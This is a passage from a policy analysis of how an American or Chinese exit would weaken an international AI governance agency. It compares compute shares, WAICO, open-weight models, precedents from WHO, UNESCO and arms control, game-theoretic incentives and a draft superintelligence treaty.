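Nobody knows what *λ* would be, since no agency has imposed such rules. It would depend mainly on what the rules required. Notifying a government of a training run is a small burden for a company and hardly seems worth moving to avoid. A company that had to wait months for approval could lose its place in the market, because leading models now stay ahead for only a short while.

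Work could also move the other way. Crowded power grids and slow permits already make it harder to build in the United States, and the June 2026 directive gave foreign customers a reason to want models and compute that Washington can't switch off. After a Chinese exit, work seems even less likely to move to China, because developers there have mostly weaker chips and cannot freely buy better ones. Even if a quarter of the other states' 18 per cent moved to China, coverage would fall only from 90 per cent to 85.5.

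### The World AI Cooperation Organization

One international AI organisation already includes one leading state but not the other. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Drawing on Reuters, TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reported that at a UN meeting the week before, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good.

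Five more states, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives a full list of 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Kazakhstan. By November the Chinese Foreign Ministry referred to 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature had just ratified the agreement, and the ministry said China had taken the lead in doing so, which suggests that many other signatories had not yet ratified it.

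If all of them do, WAICO will cover at least China's 10 per cent of compute by location. The upper limit is 28 per cent, the total outside the United States, but coverage must be well below that because the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. Malaysia is probably the largest host among the other members. If the members other than China have a quarter of the remaining 18 per cent, which is a guess, WAICO would cover about 14.5 per cent. Its coverage by ownership would be lower, because foreign companies own much of the compute in Malaysia.

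WAICO is much larger by population. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and people, but notes that most of them have limited technological capabilities. An agency can evidently have a large membership and reach only a small part of the compute.

A Chinese exit would be serious for WAICO. On the same guess, its coverage would fall by more than two-thirds, from 14.5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. It would also lose its host, since its headquarters is in Shanghai.

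Compute may be the wrong measure for an organisation with WAICO's tasks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance and keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC lists three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. The RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO's Council of members makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out.

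None of these accounts mentions inspections, limits on model training or any power to approve models, and none gives the terms on which a member may withdraw. As described, WAICO would mostly provide training and technology, and the countries that need these are already members. America's absence deprives WAICO of money, expertise and access to the best models, much as an exit from a health body would, but it leaves most of WAICO's work in place. The second premise, that an AI agency governs frontier AI capacity, therefore fails for an agency of this kind.

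### Cheaper models and open weights

All these shares describe the present frontier. Critics of compute-based governance can reply that the frontier is the wrong target, because many others will soon be able to do cheaply what only a few American companies can do today. If an agency were worried about a particular dangerous capability, that capability would then be widespread, and the exit of any one state would matter less.

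In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop.

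The rate at which costs fall varies with the subject and with how long ago models first reached a given level of performance. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games. They fell 75-fold a year when models had just reached a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year on a different set of benchmarks.

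If a service needs all of the world's AI compute today, the 18 per cent outside the two leading states could provide it once the compute required had fallen 5.6-fold. That would take about eight months if the requirement fell 13-fold a year, and about 13 months if it fell 5-fold a year. Both estimates are probably too short, because prices can fall without any saving in compute. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

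More importantly, these are the costs of running a model, not of training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of reaching the frontier grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year. Both sides of this dispute can be right, because a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to use while the frontier gets more expensive to reach.

Only the original developer of an open-weight model has to pay to train it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, or about 18 at half a byte each. A university or a medium-sized company could obtain that many chips, and an inspector looking for clusters of thousands would not notice them.

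The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of K3's hacking ability on 23 July. In one test, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, models had to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

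The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for the rate, which could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network was also weakly defended, and a real defender might notice the earlier failures. The comparison with the American models is complicated because the evaluators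 switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them.

The lag seems to be short. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, while those available 18 months earlier had made almost no progress on it. K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, which is also just over half. If the two simulations are comparable, an open-weight model roughly matched in July what the best public models could do in early 2026.

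Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives a reason to worry less about open models. Frontier developers also keep lowering the price of any given level of performance, so their customers have less reason to switch. This is a good argument about market share, and it suggests that ordinary use will stay concentrated in American companies for longer than the spread of open models implies. But it doesn't apply to users who want an open model because no company can monitor or refuse their requests.

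Whether the objection succeeds depends on the agency's threshold. It succeeds if the agency tries to control a fixed capability, such as K3's level of hacking skill, for years after the first model achieves it. The US share of the governed activity will then shrink, so an American exit would remove less and less of the agency's coverage. This would help the agency little, because it would have to find small groups of chips all over the world even if the United States stayed.

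The objection fails if the threshold rises with the frontier, so that the agency always regulates the most capable models. It also fails for dangers that could arise in the first few months of unsupervised use, for example if a new model could sharply accelerate AI research. During those months only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American, have the capability, and by the time developers elsewhere copy it, it is too late to test the original model before release.

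Open weights also change the estimate for China, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. While China is a member, the agency can ask Beijing to have such models tested before anyone publishes the weights, which cannot be recalled afterwards. A Chinese exit would remove only 10 per cent of the world's compute from the agency, but also most of the companies whose decisions determine how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. For an agency mainly concerned with that spread, it could be the more damaging of the two exits.

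## Comparison with exits from health, culture and nuclear arms bodies

The fourth premise is that a state leaving a health or culture body takes away money and expertise but little of what the body works on. This is true of the United States. Before its exit, the country supplied about 15 per cent of the revenue of the World Health Organization (WHO), and it has about 4 per cent of the world's people. It pays 8 per cent of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and has 2 per cent of the World Heritage sites. By contrast, an American exit from an AI agency would leave about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute outside the agency.

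The premise is weaker for China because it has a larger share of the world's people than of its compute. Nuclear arms treaties are a closer comparison for an AI agency than WHO or UNESCO, because they also regulate something that two states mostly own.

### The World Health Organization

WHO gets its money from dues, which governments must pay, and from voluntary contributions. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025) puts the American share at 22 per cent of the dues, the highest rate WHO charges, and 15.6 per cent of all revenue in 2022 and 2023. An Associated Press report in Newsday gave a similar projection of $958 million, or nearly 15 per cent, for the following two years.

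The activity WHO governs is harder to measure, because WHO mostly advises governments, sets standards and coordinates emergency responses. The simplest measure is the number of people it serves. The United States has about 345 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 4 per cent, and needs WHO's help less than most countries do.

The financial damage therefore falls mainly on others. In WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the Director-General forecast a $317 million shortfall in funding for salaries in 2025. Headquarters accounted for half of it and the African offices for $63 million, compared with $22 million for all of the Americas.

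After the United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025, WHO wrote off $261 million of the dues it had expected for 2024 and 2025 and lost another $259 million in voluntary contributions. The dues matter more than their size suggests because WHO can spend them as it likes and relies on such flexible money to pay its staff, whereas donors earmark most of their gifts. According to KFF, WHO cut almost 3,000 positions, or 22 per cent of its staff. That percentage is higher than the American share of WHO's revenue, though other changes in global funding contributed to the cuts.

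The American exit led WHO to cut its next base budget by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. That percentage is relative to what WHO had planned to spend. The cut was about 15 per cent relative to the previous base budget of almost $5 billion.

Other members quickly replaced some of the money by approving a 20 per cent increase in dues in May 2025 (WHO, 2025). That increase on the $887 million that WHO still expected from them would raise about $177 million over two years, or two-thirds of the dues WHO had written off. China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary gifts remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

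Expertise is harder to replace. American government scientists used to do reference laboratory work for WHO, sit on its advisory groups and join its outbreak teams, including the one that visited China in February 2020. The US health department reports in *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* that it has recalled its staff from WHO offices and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. The American share of WHO's expertise was surely larger than 4 per cent, but no one seems to have measured it.

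WHO also lost a guaranteed supply of surveillance data. The Trump administration says it is no longer bound by the International Health Regulations, under which states must report dangerous outbreaks. Some information may still reach WHO because several American states are seeking direct partnerships with it. The federal government is exploring both bilateral agreements on outbreak data and a detection system of its own.

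All this makes WHO worse at serving the other 96 per cent of the world's people. By the end of March 2025, it had funding for only 58 per cent of its budget for detecting and responding to health emergencies, although this area was already short of money before the United States left. But WHO can still work in every country where it worked before, except the United States.

The United States and WHO disagree about whether the United States has left. The US government considers its exit complete as of 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It gave the notice but still owed about $280 million when WHO's members met in May 2026. The members agreed to suspend its vote from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid, which implies that they still regard it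 as a member.

The dispute has made little practical difference. The United States stayed away from that meeting for the first time, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, and had already withdrawn its money and staff. An AI agency might likewise have a good legal case that a state was still a member, but that would not get its inspectors into the state's data centres.

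### UNESCO

The United States gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, but it remains a full member until 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

The United States pays UNESCO $75 million a year, or 8 per cent of the total budget, according to The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it*. IGCC's *Here We Go Again* puts the budget at about $1.4 billion. The American share would be 5 per cent if that sum covers one year and 11 per cent if it covers two, so 8 per cent is a reasonable middle figure.

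UNESCO had prepared for the loss and was not considering layoffs. Its statement on the exit, reproduced in Chinese and English as *关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*, notes that voluntary contributions have doubled since 2018 and that some other UN bodies depend on the United States for 40 per cent of their money.

The United States has a much smaller share of World Heritage sites, at 2.1 per cent. It got its 27th site in July 2026, when the World Heritage Committee added the Okefenokee swamp, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's Okefenokee Swamp is now a UNESCO World Heritage site* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *This Alligator-Rich Swamp in the American South* gives the new world total as 1,273 sites in 173 states.

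No other state's exit would remove many World Heritage sites either, because even the countries with the most have only about 5 per cent of the total each. Travel Extra's *UNESCO inscribes 25 new sites onto its World Heritage List* lists the sites added that month, which are in 24 countries.

Even the 2.1 per cent will probably stay covered. The duty to report on the condition of these sites comes from the World Heritage Convention, as the National Park Service's *World Heritage in the United States* explains. This is a separate treaty, so a state can leave UNESCO and remain a party to the Convention. The United States did so in 2018, and the following year the World Heritage Committee listed a group of Frank Lloyd Wright buildings, including the Guggenheim Museum in New York.

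UNESCO works on education and science as well as heritage sites. Measured by population, the United States' share would be 4 per cent, still only half its share of the budget.

### New START

Arms control between the United States and Russia is a harder case for the argument, because it shows that one exit can remove most of what an agreement governs in fields other than AI. At the start of 2025, Russia had about 5,460 nuclear warheads and the United States about 5,180, out of some 12,240 worldwide. Together they held 87 per cent, close to the 82 per cent of AI compute located in the United States and China. But the warheads are split almost evenly, while the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

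New START, the last treaty that limited the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The combined limit of 3,100 equalled only about a quarter of the world's warheads, since the treaty did not count those in storage or on short-range weapons.

Each government sent its own inspectors, so there was no agency budget to lose. But if either side had left, the treaty would have ended and no warheads would have been covered, because each side accepted limits only in return for the other's. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended this way when the United States left it in August 2019. The coverage formula, which adds up the remaining members' shares, would wrongly show half of the governed warheads as still covered.

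New START lapsed on 5 February 2026 without either side withdrawing. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. They had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance on site. A leading state can therefore shut inspectors out while it is still formally a party.

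An AI agency would have many more than two members, so it would not automatically end when one left. But after an American exit, China might not accept limits that no longer applied to its main rival. If China also left, coverage would fall from 28 to 18 per cent.

New START also gives some reason for optimism. Between 2011 and 2020, American and Russian inspectors made more than 300 visits to each other's nuclear bases and other weapons sites, so rival powers can evidently tolerate inspections of some of their most sensitive facilities. But the terms were strictly equal, and each country admitted only the other's inspectors, not those of an international agency.

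### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those states must place all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards, so it can check that none goes into bombs. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and does not require them to accept inspections. They have offered the agency access to some civilian facilities, and it inspects only a few of these.

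An American exit would therefore remove very little of what the IAEA inspects, even though the United States has more than a fifth of the world's power reactors. The agency would lose about a quarter of its regular budget, along with expertise and political support. The effect would be much like that of the exit from WHO.

An AI agency's inspectors would most need to visit the two leading states. The IAEA, by contrast, has worked for decades with the support of the leading nuclear powers but has asked them to open few of their own sites. Its record is a good guide to counting material, sealing equipment and protecting commercial secrets, but it is much weaker evidence that a leading state would stay in an agency whose main job was to inspect that state.

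Belfield's International AI Agency has this problem because it would apply IAEA-style inspections to its most powerful members. New START is the better precedent in this respect. It lasted 15 years, but inspections took place only in the first nine.

An AI agency could follow the IAEA model more closely by exempting the two leading states and inspecting everyone else. An American exit would then remove none of the inspected compute, because the agency would never have governed American activity. But the agency would reach at most 18 per cent of the world's compute and hardly any frontier training.

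Such an agency could still be useful if the main danger were more countries developing frontier AI. It would also need the leading states to enforce its rules, for example by refusing to sell chips to countries that broke them. An American exit would then weaken enforcement rather than inspection.

### The shares compared

The table compares the bodies on the same two questions. Its funding shares for an AI agency would apply if the agency charged dues at roughly the UN's rates, which are 22 per cent for the United States and about 20 per cent for China.

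| Body | State leaving | Share of funding | Share of governed activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | United States | 15.6% of revenue, 22% of dues | About 4% (population) |
| UNESCO | United States | 8% | 2% (World Heritage sites, which a separate treaty still covers) |
| New START | United States or Russia | No common budget | About half, but the treaty ends for both |
| IAEA | United States | About 25% of the regular budget | A few inspected facilities |
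| AI agency | United States | 22% | 72% (compute by location) |
| AI agency | China | About 20% | 10% (compute by location) |

The American share of funding at WHO and UNESCO is nearly four times the American share of the activity they govern, but at an AI agency it would be less than a third of the American share of activity. If the United States left, the agency would lose oversight of American AI activity and also face a budget crisis like WHO's.

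China's share of an AI agency's funding would be about twice its share of compute, so by these measures its exit would resemble an American exit from a health body. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so it would take a larger share of governed activity out of WHO than out of an AI agency that governed compute.

The fourth premise therefore does not hold for both leading states if compute is the measure. It could still hold for China if the agency focused mainly on the spread of open-weight models.

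### Outbreaks in one country

Population may be the wrong measure for a health body. An outbreak starts in one place, and a single uncooperative government can hide it from everyone else. When WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, China had reported more than 7,700 cases, while WHO (2026) counted fewer than 100 in the rest of the world. China had about 99 per cent of the known cases, an even higher share than the United States has of AI compute.

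WHO depended on China for information about the outbreak in Wuhan. WHO says it asked China for details on 31 December 2019, as soon as it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases there. The US government accuses WHO of obstructing the timely sharing of critical information, which WHO denies. Whoever is right, WHO had no power to require China to give it access.

Outbreaks differ from frontier AI in that nobody knows where the next one will start. In May 2026, WHO was dealing with Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the end of a hantavirus outbreak. If the chance of a dangerous new disease appearing in a country were proportional to its population, there would be a 4 per cent chance that it appeared first in the United States. An American exit from WHO therefore creates a small risk of a very large gap in surveillance, whereas an exit from an AI agency would immediately create a large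 gap in a place known in advance.

The share of the world's activity that an agency covers can understate the cost of some exits, because a little dangerous activity can matter more than a large share of harmless activity. North Korea had only a tiny part of the world's nuclear industry when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, so the IAEA lost almost no coverage, but North Korea tested a bomb three years later. Coverage could also understate the cost if a small state left an AI agency and then hosted one dangerous training run.

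Outbreaks are also harder to hide for long than training runs, because infected people travel. Thailand confirmed a case of the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020, less than two weeks after the first reports from Wuhan. Even a delay of a few weeks can be disastrous in a pandemic, but other countries may get no comparable warning of a training run inside a closed data centre.

China was a member of WHO throughout, and the problem was what it chose to share. WHO has no power to enter a country without its consent, so it loses little inspection power when a state leaves. An AI agency with a treaty right to enter data centres would lose that right in any state that left.

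States can also use a temporary concentration to bargain. In 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sharing virus samples with WHO's laboratories because it feared its people could not afford the vaccines companies made from them. Indonesia stayed in WHO, and four years later the organization's members adopted a framework that promised countries a fairer share of vaccines in return for samples. The members are now negotiating a broader system for sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and WHO says they extended the talks in 2026.

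That kind of bargain worked because Indonesia needed vaccines that other countries made. The United States already has the best AI models and most of the chips, so an AI agency would have much less to offer it.

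## Which tasks survive an exit, and whether the other leading state would stay bound

After an American exit, an agency could still do useful work on incident reports, research and shared chips, though less of it. Its limits on training would fail at once, because one unrestrained developer at the frontier can undo what everyone else's restraint achieves. The limits would probably fail within months of a Chinese exit for the same reason, even though China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. After either exit, the leading state that remained would usually have good reason to drop the limits too.

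### Total effort and the weakest participant

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island whose residents each build the stretch of dike along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the most careless resident decides how safe everyone is. If *eᵢ* is the effort of participant *i*, the protection is

*G* = min(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*).

For many other shared goods, the efforts add up:

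*G* = *e*₁ + … + *eₙ*.

Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate treaty still does some good after a large emitter leaves. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least. Governments could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox only after it had disappeared everywhere. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Hirshleifer also described goods for which one success is enough, such as the discovery of a vaccine.

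The table applies these ideas to the agency's tasks. For limits on training, only states that could train a frontier model count as participants. A state that lacks large clusters of chips can stay outside without weakening the limits.

| Task | Depends mainly on | After a US exit | After a Chinese exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assessment | Total effort | Continues, with less evidence on unreleased models | Nearly intact |
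| Incident reporting | Total effort | Loses most developers' reports | Loses reports from Chinese developers |
| Benefit sharing | Total effort | Loses the best models and most chips | Loses a supplier of cheap models |
| Standards | Number of users | Much weaker | Mostly intact for commercial models |
| Inspection | Total effort for certifying sites, weakest participant for reassurance | Certifies members' sites only | Wide reach, one serious blind spot |
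| Limits on training | Weakest capable participant | Fail at once | Fail within months |
| Emergency response | Weakest participant for containment, one success for remedies | Cannot order a shutdown where most models run | Cannot order one in China |

### Research, incidents, benefits and standards

Research assessment would be affected least. Scientists can test any model that is on sale, and they can download a Chinese open-weight model whether or not China is a member. After an American exit, they would lack mainly what companies learn about their models before release, such as the results of internal safety tests. The assessments would still have some value, but they would come later and be less useful as warnings.

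Each incident report is also useful on its own. The agency would lose most reports of what goes wrong during training and internal testing, because most frontier developers are American. It would still receive reports from users in member states, since a French hospital can report a model's failure no matter who made it.

A pool of chips would still work with fewer donors, though it would be smaller. But access to advanced AI is one of the main reasons for poorer states to join, so an American exit might also lead some of them to leave. A Chinese exit would do less harm, partly because China already offers training and technology through WAICO, and a state could belong to both organisations.

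Standards gain value as more companies follow them. After an American exit, members could still bar American models that fell short of the agency's standards, as states can bar flights from countries that neglect ICAO's. But airlines need places to land, whereas American AI companies have a huge market at home, so members that enforced the rule might have to go without the best models. After a Chinese exit, most companies that sell frontier models would still be in member states, but border controls can't stop people from downloading untested Chinese models.

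### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates how long a halt in frontier development would last if some countries stayed out. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

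These estimates suggest that a better measure than coverage for this task is how long the nearest developer outside the limit would take to reach the frontier. The limit protects the world for about that long. The time would be zero after an American exit, because the developers at the frontier would have left, and about six months after a Chinese exit, even though coverage would still be 90 per cent.

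A tenth of the world's compute is enough for frontier training because each run needs only a small part of it. China's roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations a year. If developers used a tenth of these chips for large training runs, they could complete about 24 runs a year at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Belfield's scheme.

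The six-month estimate is for how quickly China would catch up with the United States, not how fast it would advance on its own. Catching up may be easier than leading, because developers can study what others have already done, so Chinese progress might slow if American progress stopped. An American government that stayed in the agency would therefore have some time to watch China's progress before deciding whether to leave too.

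### Inspection and emergency response

If a leading state left, inspectors could still certify individual data centres wherever they had access. But they could no longer assure each government that nobody else was secretly breaking the limits, because they could not inspect a large share of frontier AI capacity.

In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could take part in such a run. The compute outside the agency would equal about 380 sites of that size filled with H100s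 after a Chinese exit, and nearly 3,000 after an American one.

The agency could still use satellite images to estimate roughly how much capacity the departed state had. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by their electrical substations and the heat they give off. But the agency couldn't tell from the images whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

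An exit would also lose the agency the departing state's intelligence about other states. Scher and colleagues expect members' intelligence services to be a key source of evidence. The United States and China have the strongest reasons to watch each other, so after an American exit the agency might know less about China as well.

In an emergency, the agency could not order a shutdown in a state that had left. Members could still cut off a foreign model within their own borders, with the kind of national kill switch that Mottley wants. If copies of a dangerous model had already spread, containing it would depend on the least cooperative country that held a copy. Remedies are easier to obtain, because one company that finds and publishes a fix for a software flaw helps everyone, and American companies would often have a commercial reason to do so even after an exit.

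### When the remaining leader would keep the limits

Suppose each leading state can keep the limits or leave. The table ranks the four outcomes for one of them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in three standard games.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limits | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It leaves and the other stays | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both leave | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It stays and the other leaves | 1 | 1 | 2 |

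In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by leaving whatever the other does, so both leave and end up worse off than under the limits. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a deer together but only a hare alone. In this game, a state does best if both keep the limits, and it leaves only if it expects the other to leave. In chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, the worst outcome is that neither gives way.

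Once the other leader has left, only the last two rows matter. The remaining leader then prefers to leave in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, although the first exit is much less likely in a stag hunt. Afterwards, both states in a stag hunt would like to return if each could trust the other to do the same, while in a prisoner's dilemma each would rather that only the other returned. A leader keeps to the limits on its own only in chicken, because there it fears a two-sided race more than falling behind.

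The kind of game the two states are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose a state values a catastrophe at 0 and mutual limits at 1, and that the limits remove the danger. If winning the race is worth *W* and a one-sided race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, leaving first is worth (1 − *p*)*W*. A state therefore gains by leaving first only if *W* is greater than 1/(1 − *p*).

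At a 10 per cent risk, *W* would have to be more than 1.11. If the catastrophe is human extinction, winning would have to be better than parity by more than a ninth of the difference between parity and extinction. Few national advantages are worth that much. At a risk of one in a thousand, about a thousandth of that difference would be enough, and a government could easily believe that leading in AI was worth that much.

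Scher and colleagues treat the game as something like a stag hunt. They call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose", say the incentive to cheat is illusory, and consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction reason enough for an agreement. The calculation supports them, but only for leaders who believe the risk is that high. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary is in a prisoner's dilemma, and so is its rival if the rival thinks the same.

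A similar calculation applies to the remaining leader. Suppose a race by one country carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a race by both carries 12 per cent. The remaining leader is then better off staying out only if it values a world led by its rival at least 98 per cent as much as a world with two equal leaders (0.88 divided by 0.90). If its joining raised the risk to 30 per cent instead, the threshold would fall to 78 per cent.

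China would therefore have little reason to keep the limits after an American exit. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so Chinese restraint would probably reduce the overall danger only slightly. American restraint after a Chinese exit could do more, since American companies determine how fast the frontier advances, and their lead would let them wait for a while without losing much. But this reason for restraint would weaken as Chinese developers caught up.

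Precedents are mixed on whether other states stay bound after one leaves. Scher and colleagues note that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia announced only in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. Those six years are weak evidence of restraint, because the United States had left in response to Russian violations. No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, but each country's emissions cuts still helped without American participation. Limits on AI training are more like the missile treaty than the Paris Agreement.

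A second exit might also be partial. China could drop the limits and remain a member for the standards, the shared benefits and the influence. It would give up little by staying, and with the United States gone it would be the most powerful member.

### A draft treaty with two states at its centre

Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of a treaty between the United States, China and as many other countries as will join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until developers could proceed safely.

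It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval. Owners must keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

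The two leading states would at first be the only members of the organisation's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The council's members would also fund the regular budget.

An American exit would therefore disrupt the organisation itself and reduce its coverage. Unless the council had already expanded, China would be its only member and could decide everything alone, which American allies would be unlikely to accept. Nobody could approve new runs above 10²² operations until the members had rewritten the rules. Because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, the United States would keep what it had learned about Chinese data centres.

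Even without leaving, the United States or China could block surprise inspections of suspected sites, including its own, because each inspection needs the consensus of a council on which both states sit. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments run independent checks.

A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over all its monitored chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues want barriers like these partly because, if one country left to race for superintelligence, "others might follow".

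For the United States, this would mean surrendering or destroying roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, based on the stock at the end of 2025. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to comply.

Under the draft treaty, states that leave or never join may not own or operate chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Members would refuse to sell them chips and could impose sanctions. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The other members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

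Such threats might deter a small state, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each leading state permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for any such treaty did not yet exist.

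### Whether concentration makes agreement easier

The concentration that makes one state's exit so damaging could also make the damage easier to repair. If the other members had stayed, the United States could raise coverage from 28 per cent to 100 by rejoining. If the world's compute were instead split equally among ten states and seven left, the agency would have to win back seven governments, each of which might wait for the others to return first.

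On verification, Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that keeping AI chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract or pressure nearly every other state.

Scher and Thiergart also consider a future in which strict export controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead. The federal government could then control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, and international cooperation might be unnecessary. An American exit from an agency would then do little harm, provided the government regulated American companies as strictly as the agency would have.

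In this scenario, the whole world depends on one government's policies. A state that left because it disliked the agency's limits would be unlikely to impose the same limits at home. The scenario also requires the American lead to be secure, and a six-month lead is small.

Two governments that deal with each other regularly can also punish an exit over time. Suppose the numbers for the prisoner's dilemma are yearly payoffs, and a state values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before. If one state's exit leads the other to abandon the limits for good, keeping them is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while leaving is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the limits is at least as good as leaving if *δ* is at least one half, and for most governments *δ* is probably higher than that.

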